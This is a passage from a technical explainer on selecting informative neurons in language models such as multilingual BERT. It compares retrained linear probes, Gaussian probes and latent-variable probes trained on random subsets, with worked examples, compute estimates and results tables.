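| 250 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 89% | 83% |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 93% | 90% |
| 768 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 94% | 93% |

The retrained probe had the higher average at every size. The inequality for training data did not guarantee this, because both probes used an elastic net penalty and early stopping. The gap in NMI was largest at 100 neurons (0.17) and almost disappeared at 500. The conditional Poisson probe did worse with all 768 neurons than with 500. The full set cannot carry less information than a subset of it, so the probe must have used the information less well.

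The gap affects estimates of how widely a network spreads information about a property. Retrained probes reached an NMI of 0.36 with 50 random neurons, while the shared probe needed 100 to reach 0.35. The shared probe would therefore make the information seem about twice as dispersed.

Because the subsets were random, both probes used the same neurons, so Stańczak and colleagues attribute the gap to parameter sharing. The gap does not measure how much worse a search would choose if it used the shared probe. A probe that underestimated every subset by the same amount would still rank them correctly, and greedy selection would pick the same neurons as with retraining. If the errors varied from subset to subset, as they do for A and B, the search could pick the wrong neurons.

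The results also vary a lot around these averages. Even at 768 neurons, where only one subset is possible, the retrained NMI had a standard deviation of 0.13, which must come from differences between the six properties. Stańczak and colleagues don't report how often the shared probe beat the retrained one on the same subset.

### What the "upper bound" does not bound

Other kinds of probe could score higher than the retrained linear probe. Stańczak and colleagues trained shared probes with one or two hidden layers on selected properties. With 500 neurons, these scored 0.80, slightly above the retrained linear probe's 0.79, though the difference is far smaller than the variation between properties. With 100 neurons, they scored 0.43 and 0.44, below the retrained linear probe's 0.52. Retraining a probe with hidden layers for every subset would presumably have done better still.

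It also does not limit the true information. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Many researchers prefer simple probes because they think a complex one may learn the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that learning the task and finding the structure are the same in terms of information.

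By their argument, if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, then the vectors identify the sentence and contain everything that it reveals about a word's tense. In exact arithmetic, the same could hold for a single neuron if no two words in context ever produced precisely the same activation. Every subset would then carry the same information, so information alone couldn't justify choosing one subset over another. Subsets would still differ in how easily a probe can extract that information from a limited number of training words. Retraining a linear probe answers the narrower but useful question of what a linear probe can extract.

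The scores in the table also don't set an upper limit on the best subset's score. If a property depended on one pair of neurons, like A and B, only about 1 in 240 random subsets of 50 neurons would contain both. A search for good neurons could easily score much higher than the average of 0.36.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have a similar problem when they try to find out which pixels matter. One test that takes little compute is to blank out the supposedly important pixels and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that accuracy may fall just because the classifier was never trained on images with missing pixels. Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new network on the altered images.

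A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the mismatch between the original network and its new inputs.

They also built a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the uninformative features look important. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed and removal of the informative ones began.

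A network retrained for ROAR may rely on different pixels from the original, so its accuracy is indirect evidence about the original. Selection by retrained probes largely avoids this problem, because the representation being studied stays the same however many probes a researcher trains. Redundancy is a problem for both methods. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at several levels.

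Retraining also took considerable compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods at five levels, with three runs each. These 120 training runs were too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

### Hours against minutes

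A probe is far smaller than an image classifier, but greedy selection requires training many more models. Selecting 50 of BERT's neurons takes 37,175 fits, which would take ten hours and twenty minutes at one second per probe. At the same speed, all 29 combinations of language and property that Stańczak and colleagues studied would take twelve and a half days. Selecting 50 of the 16,384 neurons in one MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B would take nine and a half days for a single property.

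Stańczak and colleagues roughly compare how long the methods take for English number on one Nvidia RTX 2070, a consumer graphics card. Retraining took "multiple hours", while the Gaussian probe, the Poisson probe (a simpler relative of the conditional Poisson probe) and a linear probe trained once on all neurons took a few minutes or even seconds. They give no time for the conditional Poisson probe.

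They also don't state how many retrained probes those hours cover. If three hours covered a full greedy search, each fit took about 0.3 seconds. If they covered only the 501 fits in the random-subset test for English number, each fit took over 20 seconds, and a greedy search at that speed would take more than nine days.

### Cheaper ways to retrain

Screening is a simple way to reduce the number of fits. It scores every neuron with a quick calculation, and probes are then retrained only on the most promising ones. Cutting 768 neurons to 100 reduces a search for 50 from 37,175 fits to 3,775, or about an hour at one second each. But scoring each neuron on its own would discard B. A safer method screens again at every step, for instance with the error correlations that orthogonal matching pursuit uses, and retrains probes only for the best 20 candidates. That takes 1,000 fits, or about 17 minutes,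 though like any greedy search it could still miss A and B.

A warm start shortens each fit by starting the new probe from the current probe's weights, with a weight of zero for the added neuron. A linear probe with a cross-entropy loss reaches the same result from any starting point if it is trained to convergence, so a warm start changes only the training time. Stopping early is riskier. After B is added to A, the weight on A has to grow from 0.5 to 50.5, so a probe that took only a few small steps would greatly undervalue B.

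The fits within one greedy step are independent, so a graphics card can also train them together. For English tense, the search trains 37,175 linear probes on 17,488 words. One pass through the data takes about 16 billion multiplications across all the probes, and a thousand passes, including the gradients, take roughly 33 trillion. A card that performs several trillion operations per second could in principle finish the arithmetic in under a minute. Moving data through memory would add time, but most of the ten hours in the earlier estimate would be the overhead of running tiny jobs one after another. Batching helps less with complex probes, since a hidden layer of 100 units multiplies the arithmetic by about 100.

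For probes with hidden layers, another option is to approximate the retrained probe without training it in full. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, developed such a method for measuring how much a network's predictions suffer without a given input. They train the network *f* once on all inputs, giving parameters θ, and replace the input in question with its average. They then estimate how the parameters would change in response, treating the network as linear in small changes ω:

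$$f_{\theta+\omega}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + \omega^\top \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

Finding the best ω is then a linear regression of the network's errors on its gradients, with a penalty that keeps ω small. In a simulation with four inputs and 1,000 examples, this "lazy" method was about as accurate as retraining and took 0.6 seconds, including choosing the penalty, instead of 7.5. On climate data with 220 inputs, the speedup was smaller, from 3.2 seconds to 1.8. The method helps little with a linear probe. Such a probe is already linear in its weights, so its gradients are the activations, and the lazy step amounts to refitting the probe with a penalty.

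Gao and colleagues also calculated the error from not refitting at all. In a linear model with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation ρ, removing the input with coefficient β raises the squared error by β²(1 − ρ²) if the other coefficient is refitted, and by β² if it is not. At a correlation of 0.9, skipping the refit overstates the removed input's importance more than fivefold, because refitting the other coefficient would have compensated for most of the loss.

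In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) extended the lazy method to the loss that most probes use. They trained a network to distinguish handwritten eights from nines and measured the importance of the bottom half of the image. The estimate was 14 times the retrained value without refitting and 1.72 times with lazy refitting. For a small region near the middle, the factors were 4.1 and 1.07. The final lazy fit took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but that excludes 30 earlier fits used to choose the penalty. If each took about as long as the final fit, the lazy method was several times slower than retraining overall.

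Greedy selection is harder to approximate than the removal of one input. A subset of 10 neurons leaves out 758, so the right parameters may be far from those of the full probe, and the linear approximation can fail over that distance. Gao and colleagues did get close to the retrained results on the climate data after removing up to 99% of the inputs. It might still be better to start from the probe on the current set, since each candidate adds only one neuron to it. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler shortcut on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, taking a single training step from the full model's parameters. This nearly matched full retraining and was five times as fast, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

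The option that takes the least compute is to select neurons by some other method and retrain only on the final subset. This takes one fit, or 50 for a curve showing every size up to 50. Retraining keeps parameter sharing from lowering the reported score, so a reader can trust the score as an estimate of what those neurons reveal, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of neurons.

### Newer models

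The benchmark figures date from 2022 and come from multilingual BERT, a 2018 model. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between retrained and shared-parameter probes on a language model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent work retrains probes only after selecting the neurons. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled ones in six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They selected between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons across all layers, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then fitted new probes to the selected neurons. For comparison, they fitted probes to 30 random subsets of each size. About 10 selected neurons were enough for a probe to work well. Probes on random neurons also did better than chance, and the selected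 neurons' advantage was largest in the smallest subsets.

Sharing parameters may still hurt probe performance in newer models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar penalty to select neurons that predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B. Across three settings, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with other neurons. Strong correlations make the best weight for one neuron depend on which others are present, as with A and B. But they don't show how much performance would drop, because a shared probe loses little when the correlated neurons are copies of one another.

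## Gaussian probes: fit once, then read off any subset

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided retraining by using a probe that consists of statistics on how the activations vary for each label. The weights for any subset of neurons are computed from these statistics rather than learned directly.

### Fitting the probe

For English tense, a researcher splits the training words into 9,359 past-tense and 8,129 present-tense ones, then computes the mean activation of each neuron and the covariance of each pair of neurons within each group. The covariance is positive if two neurons tend to be high or low together and zero if they are uncorrelated. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For BERT, each tense has 768 means and 295,296 distinct variances and covariances.

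The probe assumes that the activations within each tense follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. For label *v*, with mean vector μ<sub>v</sub> and covariance matrix Σ<sub>v</sub>, the density is

$$\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v) = |2\pi\Sigma_v|^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_v)^\top \Sigma_v^{-1}(h-\mu_v)\right)$$

Bayes' rule then converts the densities for the different labels into probabilities:

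$$p(v\mid h)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_{v'},\Sigma_{v'})}$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of words with label *v*, which matters when one label is much more common than another.

Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. If the labels have different covariance matrices, the log-odds contain squares and products of activations, and the boundary between two labels can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. The probe can therefore predict the label from the two coin flips in the earlier example, where a linear probe failed, because the flips are positively correlated under one label and negatively correlated under the other. Neither flip predicts the label alone, so greedy search would still not favor either one as its first pick.

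*WAQS* (2026), a paper on steering language models, points out that if the labels share one covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and a linear probe is enough. Separate matrices may add little in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with separate and shared matrices on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using eight combinations of the model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. Separate matrices scored 0.921 and a shared one 0.913, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.04 in each score.

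### Deleting rows and columns

Any subset of the coordinates of a multivariate Gaussian is also Gaussian, with its means, variances and covariances unchanged. A researcher can therefore get the probe for a subset of neurons by deleting the other neurons' entries from the mean vector and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix.

For the neurons A, B and C from the greedy selection example, the past-tense mean is (1, 0, 1), the present-tense mean is (−1, 0, −1), and both tenses have the covariance matrix

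$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&0\\4&4.04&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A and B have a covariance of 4 because they share the noise *n*. C's covariances with A and B are zero because its noise is independent of theirs. Deleting the second row and column leaves the matrix for A and C, and deleting the third row and column leaves the matrix for A and B. When the tenses are equally common and have the same covariance matrix, the log-odds of past tense are 2μ<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*h*, where μ is the past-tense mean.

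| Neurons kept | Past-tense mean | Rows of the covariance matrix | Log-odds of past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (4) | 0.5A |
| B | 0 | (4.04) | 0 |
| C | 1 | (1) | 2C |
| A and C | (1, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) | 0.5A + 2C |
| A and B | (1, 0) | (4, 4), (4, 4.04) | 50.5A − 50B |

These are the best possible weights for each subset, the same ones that a linear probe could reach only by retraining.

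For a present-tense verb with activations of 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the probe on A alone gives log-odds of 0.75 for past tense, or a 68% probability, so it misclassifies the verb. Including B changes the log-odds to −49.25, which makes the probability of present tense almost 1.

The deletion has to come before the matrix inversion. The inverse of the matrix for A and B has 25.25 in its top left corner. Deleting B from the inverse would leave that entry unchanged and give A alone a weight of 50.5, about a hundred times too large.

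The same shortcut was used five years earlier on hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths for each pixel. In *Fast forward feature selection for the nonlinear classification of hyperspectral images*, Fauvel, Dechesne and colleagues (2015) fitted one Gaussian per type of land cover, then evaluated subsets of wavelengths by deleting rows and columns from the covariance matrices. They also avoided refitting during cross-validation by subtracting the held-out pixels' contribution from the means and covariances.

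### When examples are few

The Irish data has only 177 plural words for training. Across 768 neurons, the activations for these words don't vary in at least 592 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the Gaussian density is undefined. The 50-by-50 block for a subset of 50 neurons would normally have an inverse, but its 1,275 distinct entries would still be estimated from 177 words.

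Fauvel and colleagues recommend at least as many examples per class as there are distinct numbers in the covariance matrix, which is 5,050 for 100 features. If the matrix only has to be invertible, 101 examples are usually enough because each one supplies 100 measurements, but the estimates will be poor.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues deal with small samples by adding a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data comes in. Theirs is a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior. The inverse-Wishart part is a distribution over covariance matrices, and the Gaussian part is a distribution over means. This combination has an exact formula for the most probable parameters given the data. With their settings, which centre the prior on the measured mean, the mean stays as measured and the covariance becomes

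$$\Sigma_v^\star=\frac{N_v\,\hat\Sigma_v+\operatorname{diag}(\hat\Sigma_v)}{N_v+2d+4}$$

where Σ̂<sub>v</sub> is the covariance matrix measured from the *N*<sub>v</sub> training words with label *v*, and diag keeps its variances and replaces everything else with zeros. The second term in the numerator has about as much influence as one extra word. That is enough to give every direction some variance, so the inverse exists.

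The denominator, however, makes the variances too small. For BERT, 2*d* + 4 is 1,540, so the formula shrinks the variances to about a tenth of their measured values for Irish plurals, 43% for Irish singulars, which have 1,181 training words, and about 85% for the two English tenses. This makes the probe overconfident, especially for rare labels.

It also means that deleting rows and columns isn't quite equivalent to refitting. The formula uses *d* = 768 even for a two-neuron subset, so for Irish plurals it divides by 1,717, whereas a probe fitted to those two neurons alone would divide by 185. A simple remedy is to use the average covariance under the updated distribution instead of the most probable one. The denominator then becomes *N*<sub>v</sub> + 1, which removes nearly all the shrinkage.

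### What it costs to score a subset

Reading off a subset's parameters takes almost no computation, since a probe on 50 neurons only needs 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances copied for each label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that their method yields a probe for any subset in constant time, and Fauvel and colleagues say that the smaller models require no extra computation, which is nearly true of this step. But a greedy search also has to score each probe, and the density formula used for scoring contains the inverse and determinant of the covariance matrix.

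The usual method is a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. For 50 neurons, this takes about 21,000 multiplications. Computing the density for one word then takes about 1,250 more per label, or 2.6 million per label for the 2,059 validation words for English tense. The whole search for 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, with two labels, takes about 65 billion multiplications. Retraining linear probes for the same search took roughly 33 trillion in the earlier estimate, about 500 times as many.

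A search can save most of this work too, because all the candidate subsets in one greedy step contain the same set *S* of neurons already chosen. For a new neuron *j*,

$$p(h_S, h_j\mid v)=p(h_S\mid v)\;p(h_j\mid h_S, v)$$

The first factor is already available from the previous step. The second is a one-dimensional Gaussian, whose mean and variance come from adding one row to the triangular matrix.

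Suppose the search has chosen A and is now testing B. Among words with a given value of A, B averages A − 1 for past-tense words and A + 1 for present-tense words. In both cases the variance is 4.04 − 4²/4 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2. For the word with A = 1.5 and B = 2.5, these averages are 0.5 and 2.5, so B is ten standard deviations from the past-tense average and equal to the present-tense one. This lowers the log-odds by 50, from 0.75 to −49.25, the same answer as before. With such updates, the whole search takes about 4 billion multiplications instead of 65 billion.

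Others have used related updates. *Jointly Informative Feature Selection Made Tractable by Gaussian Modeling* updates the inverses of covariance matrices at each step instead of recomputing them. Lagrange (2016), in *Operational Feature Selection in Gaussian Mixture Models*, used update rules for the same type of classifier and tested a version of the search that can discard features it chose earlier.

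The implementation in NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, is slower because it builds a new Gaussian from scratch for every candidate, although it copies the means and covariances. Its documentation advises selecting fewer than 400 neurons. Unlike the original method, NeuroX scores candidates on the training words, so it can select a neuron only because its covariances happen to fit those words. A separate validation set would help to catch this.

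### Results for 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the probe to compare multilingual fastText with the final layer of multilingual BERT. They used greedy search to select 50 neurons for each grammatical property in each language. All the experiments together took less than three days on one Tesla K80, a graphics card that was already old in 2020.

With two neurons, fastText had an average NMI of 0.306, about twice BERT's. The gap narrowed to 0.053 by 50 neurons, because fastText gained little after about 10 neurons, while BERT kept improving until about 35. In some cases, two fastText neurons accounted for half the information the probe found in 50.

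One exception was the Indic languages, where BERT scored higher than fastText even with two neurons. With 50 neurons, BERT also scored higher on animacy, gender and number, while fastText scored higher on most other properties.

These results come from two systems from the late 2010s. They also depend on how well a Gaussian fits the activations, and the quality of that fit varied widely from neuron to neuron.

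### Neurons that are not Gaussian

The probe uses only each neuron's mean, variance and covariances with other neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to −1 or +1 for past-tense verbs, equally often. For present-tense verbs, it is close to 0 half of the time and close to −1.41 and +1.41 a quarter of the time each. The tenses would be easy to tell apart on a plot. But both have a mean of 0 and a variance of almost exactly 1, so the probe fits practically the same bell curve to both and gives each tense a probability of about 50% for every word.

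Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two neurons in fastText that carry information about grammatical number in Portuguese, but whose joint distribution does not look Gaussian. The Gaussian probe did not favour them. The researchers found them with a different model, which mixes a Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution to allow for far more extreme values. Antverg and Belinkov point out that greedy search is unlikely to select such neurons, because adding them barely improves the probe's score.

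A poor fit can reduce accuracy more than missing a useful neuron does. In some of Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell as they added neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

### Accurate but overconfident

That was not typical. Stańczak and colleagues also tested the Gaussian probe on random subsets, this time for all 29 combinations of language and property. Its average accuracy was good, but its average NMI was very poor.

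| Neurons | Mean NMI | Standard deviation of NMI | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.43 | 69% |
| 50 | −1.20 | 2.82 | 80% |
| 100 | −3.97 | 8.62 | 84% |
| 250 | −61.70 | 186.15 | 88% |
| 500 | −413.80 | 1,175.31 | 88% |
| 768 | −1,067.08 | 2,420.08 | 87% |

With 50 neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate than the conditional Poisson probe, which averaged 73%. But the Gaussian probe's NMI was −1.20, far worse than the 0 that a probe can get without using the activations.

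The two measures can disagree this much because the probe is badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often it is right. An NMI of −1,067 means the cross-entropy is 1,068 times the entropy of the label. If the entropy were 1 bit and all the excess came from the 13% of words the probe got wrong, each of those words would add about 8,200 bits on average, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>8200</sup>. Such a word still counts as only one mistake in the accuracy score, the same as if the probe had given the correct label a probability of 49%.

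The worst cases dominate the averages, as the standard deviations suggest. On subsets of 50 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe had the higher NMI in only 58% of the experiments. So the Gaussian probe is often a good choice for a small subset, but it sometimes fails badly. Stańczak and colleagues attribute its strength on small subsets to its curved decision boundaries, and its failures to neurons that a Gaussian describes poorly.

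For example, suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 0 for both tenses and a standard deviation of 1 for the past and 1.2 for the present. If its activation for some word is 10, the log-odds in favour of the present are about 15, or odds of more than three million to one. Such an extreme value would almost never occur if neurons were truly Gaussian, but a real neuron may occasionally produce one for reasons unrelated to tense. The Gaussian probe's log-odds grow with the square of the activation, rather than in proportion to it as a linear probe's do.

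Larger subsets probably make this worse because they contain more redundant neurons. If two neurons have nearly identical activations, the difference between them has a tiny variance. The density formula divides by that variance, so a small error in estimating it, or a slightly unusual word, can change the log-odds greatly.

The prior can cause overconfidence even when every neuron is perfectly Gaussian. With ten independent neurons that carry no information about number in Irish, the formula still shrinks the plural variances more than the singular ones, so a typical word looks like an outlier among plurals. This alone would make the probe favour the singular for an average word by log-odds of about 30, or trillions to one. Stańczak and colleagues also used the most probable parameters under a prior based on the data, so a similar effect may have contributed to their figures.

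One partial fix is temperature scaling, which divides all of a probe's log-odds by one constant chosen on held-out words. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any predicted label. Neither study reports trying it. A greedy search would have to apply it before comparing candidates, because otherwise an informative neuron that also makes the probe more overconfident may score below a less informative one.

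### The best score of any smaller subset

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw the decline in their own results. For grammatical case in five languages, the estimated information rose at first and then fell as the search added more neurons. The fall must come from the probe, and their repair is the rule mentioned earlier, which gives each set of neurons *C* the best estimate from any of its subsets:

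$$\text{LBMI}(C)=\max_{C'\subseteq C}\left[H(Y)-\text{cross-entropy on } C'\right]$$

LBMI stands for lower-bound mutual information. Dividing it by the entropy of the label gives the normalised version, which is 0.306 for fastText. The paper treats accuracy the same way.

A set of 50 neurons has about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets, so a researcher can only take the maximum over the subsets the search has scored. If the NMI were 0.30 with 10 neurons, 0.35 with 20 and 0.15 with 50, the reported scores would be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35.

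The repaired curve never falls, so it doesn't show where the probe begins to fail. When the curve levels off, as BERT's does at around 35 neurons, the later neurons may carry no new information, or they may carry information that the Gaussian probe cannot use.

The comparison with the full vector has the same problem. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the Gaussian probe was hardly more accurate on all 768 neurons than on the 50 selected ones. But in experiments by Stańczak and colleagues, that probe reached 87% accuracy on all 768 neurons, while an ordinary linear probe reached 95%. The full vector therefore held information that the Gaussian probe missed, and some of it may have been in neurons outside the selected 50.

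The repair also makes results harder to compare between papers. Stańczak and colleagues report the unrepaired scores, which can be far below zero. A repaired score cannot fall below about zero if the empty set counts as a subset, because a probe with no neurons can always use the label frequencies.

Taking the maximum over test scores also biases the result slightly upward, since the highest of 50 noisy estimates probably benefited from chance. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the subset size on the validation words and reporting only that subset's test score. Plotting the original curve next to the repaired one, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did for grammatical case, shows where the probe starts to get worse.

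## Probes trained on random subsets

The Gaussian probe fails when the activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Stańczak and colleagues avoid this assumption by training an ordinary classifier on thousands of randomly drawn subsets of neurons. They call it a latent-variable probe because they model the subset as a hidden, or latent, variable.

### The bound

Let *p*<sub>θ</sub>(π | *C*, *h*) be the probability that the probe gives to label π when it receives only the activations in subset *C*. If the subset is hidden, the probability of the label is an average over all subsets:

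$$p_\theta(\pi\mid h)=\sum_{C\subseteq D}p_\theta(\pi\mid C,h)\,p(C)$$

The prior *p*(*C*) is the weight of each subset in the average, and Stańczak and colleagues weight all subsets equally. Ideally they would choose the parameters θ that maximise the logarithm of this average, summed over the training words. With 2<sup>768</sup> terms per word, that is impossible to compute, so they maximise a lower bound instead. The bound uses a second distribution over subsets, *q*(*C*), which is easy to sample from:

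$$\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(\pi\mid h) &= \log\sum_{C} q(C)\,\frac{p_\theta(\pi\mid C,h)\,p(C)}{q(C)}\\
&\ge \sum_{C} q(C)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\pi\mid C,h)\,p(C)}{q(C)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_\theta(\pi\mid C,h)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(C)\right]+H(q)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line multiplies and divides each term by *q*(*C*), which turns the sum into an average over subsets drawn from *q*. The second uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downward. The third splits the result into three terms:

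- The first term is the average log-likelihood of the correct label over subsets drawn from *q*. It is the only term that contains the probe's weights.
- The second is a constant, −768 log 2 for BERT, because the prior weights all subsets equally.
- *H*(*q*) is the entropy of *q*. It is largest when *q* spreads its draws evenly, so it discourages *q* from settling on a few subsets.

Suppose there are two neurons, and the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 with no neurons, 0.6 with the first, 0.5 with the second and 0.9 with both. The average is 0.625, and its logarithm is −0.470. If *q* draws the four subsets equally often, the bound is −0.501, slightly below that. The bound would be exact if *q* drew each subset in proportion to the correct label's probability with that subset, here 20, 24, 20 and 36% of the time. But the best proportions differ from word to word, and Stańczak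 and colleagues use the same *q* for every word, so some gap usually remains.

Maximising the bound with respect to the probe's weights is simple. The researcher draws subsets from *q*, sets the activations outside each subset to zero, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

### Two ways to draw a subset

Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of *q*, both from the theory of survey sampling. In Poisson sampling, each neuron *i* has a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> > 0 and its own coin, which lands heads with probability *w*<sub>i</sub>/(1 + *w*<sub>i</sub>). The subset consists of the neurons whose coins land heads, so

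$$q(C)=\prod_{i\in C}\frac{w_i}{1+w_i}\;\prod_{i\notin C}\frac{1}{1+w_i}$$

A neuron with a weight of 1 is included 50% of the time, and one with a weight of 3 is included 75% of the time. Drawing a subset takes 768 coin flips, and the entropy of *q* is a sum of 768 terms.

Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size first. Stańczak and colleagues draw a size *k* uniformly, then draw a subset of that size with probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights:

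$$q(C\mid k)=\frac{1}{Z_k}\prod_{i\in C}w_i,\qquad Z_k=\sum_{|C'|=k}\;\prod_{i\in C'}w_i$$

With three neurons of weights 1, 2 and 3 and a subset size of 2, the products for the three pairs are 2, 3 and 6. They add up to 11, so the pairs have probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.

For larger sets there are far too many subsets to list. Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, use the same kind of sampling to generate text, and describe a standard shortcut. Let *W*(*n*, *k*) be the sum of products over all size-*k* subsets of the first *n* neurons. Each such subset either leaves out neuron *n* or contains it, so

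$$W(n,k)=W(n-1,k)+w_n\,W(n-1,k-1)$$

with *W*(*n*, 0) = 1, and *W*(*n*, *k*) = 0 if *k* is larger than *n*. In the example, *W*(3, 2) = 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. The same table gives a way to draw the subset. Starting from the last neuron, the algorithm includes neuron *n* with probability *w*<sub>n</sub>*W*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)/*W*(*n*, *k*), where *k* is the number of neurons still needed. It includes the third neuron with probability 9/11 and then the second with probability 2/3, which gives that pair its correct probability of 6/11.

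The full table for BERT has about 590,000 entries, whereas Poisson sampling flips 768 coins. Survey statisticians can build the table once and reuse it, but a probe needs a new table at every training step because the neurons' weights change. Computing the entropy also takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons. Stańczak and colleagues therefore recommend Poisson sampling for large experiments, although conditional Poisson sampling gives somewhat better estimates.

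Drawing subset sizes uniformly helps mainly on small subsets, probably because the probe trains on a wider range of sizes. If a fair coin flip decides whether to include each of 768 neurons, the average subset has 384 neurons and the standard deviation is only 14. The chance of drawing 50 or fewer is about 1 in 10<sup>152</sup>, so the probe would never train on subsets of the size researchers usually want. With uniform sizes, that chance is about 6.5%.

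In surveys, the variation in sample size is a nuisance. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, call it a fundamental flaw of Poisson sampling because researchers who pay for each label have a fixed budget. Their method eliminates the variation by using conditional Poisson sampling. In probe training, however, the sizes of Poisson samples vary too little. Fixing the size of each draw helps because the researcher can then choose how often each size comes up.

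### Training

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw five subsets from *q*.
2. For each subset, replace the other neurons' activations with zeros and compute the log-likelihood of the training labels.
3. Adjust the probe's weights by ordinary gradient ascent, averaging over the five subsets.
4. Adjust the sampling weights so that *q* more often draws subsets on which the probe predicts well.

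The fourth part needs a special technique because including a neuron is a yes-or-no event, which has no gradient. For any score *f*(*C*),

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[f(C)\right]=\mathbb{E}_q\left[f(C)\,\nabla_\phi\log q(C)\right]$$

where φ<sub>i</sub> = log *w*<sub>i</sub>. This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. It needs only the scores of the sampled subsets and the gradient of log *q*. For Poisson sampling, the gradient of log *q* for a neuron is 1 minus its inclusion probability if the neuron is in the subset, and minus that probability if it is not.

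Suppose a neuron has a 0.5 probability of being included in each subset, and the log-likelihood is −0.2 in a subset with the neuron and −0.6 in one without it. The two contributions are −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 and −0.6 × −0.5 = 0.3. Their average is 0.1, so the neuron's sampling weight rises. In practice, hundreds of other neurons also enter or leave the subset between draws, so an estimate from five subsets is very noisy.

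Stańczak and colleagues found that multiplying the entropy term by 0.01 slightly improved the results. This can change *q* a lot. If including a neuron raises the average log-likelihood by *g* and the entropy has weight λ, the best probability for its coin is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/λ</sup>). For *g* = 0.01, this probability is 50.2% with the full entropy term and 73% with the reduced one. With the full term, nearly all coins would stay close to fair, so *q* would include useful and useless neurons with almost the same probability. Because entropy is never negative here, the objective with the reduced term is still a valid lower bound, but a looser one.

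Training ran for up to 2,000 passes through the data and stopped early if the score on a held-out tenth of the training words had not improved for 50 passes. The L1 and L2 penalties on the probe's weights both had a coefficient of 10<sup>−5</sup>, though the exact values mattered little in a preliminary search.

### Searching with the finished probe

After training, the researcher discards *q* and runs greedy forward selection on the validation words with the probe's weights frozen. To score a candidate subset, the search sets all other activations to zero and adds up the log-likelihoods.

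For a linear probe, this takes very little computation. The log-odds of past tense are a sum with one term per neuron, so the search can store each word's total for the current set and test a new neuron by adding one product, its weight times its activation. Choosing 50 of BERT's neurons for English tense takes about 77 million multiplications (37,175 × 2,059), compared with 4 billion for the fastest version of the Gaussian search. Training the probe takes roughly 134 billion, for a thousand passes through the 17,488 training words with five subsets each, which is still about 250 times fewer than retraining a probe for every candidate.

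Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for a missing activation. If a neuron's activation averages 5, replacing it with 0 shifts the log-odds of a word by five times the neuron's weight on average. The probe has only one intercept, so it cannot correct this shift for all subsets at once. Subtracting each neuron's average activation beforehand would remove the average shift.

### The probe that always trains on the full set

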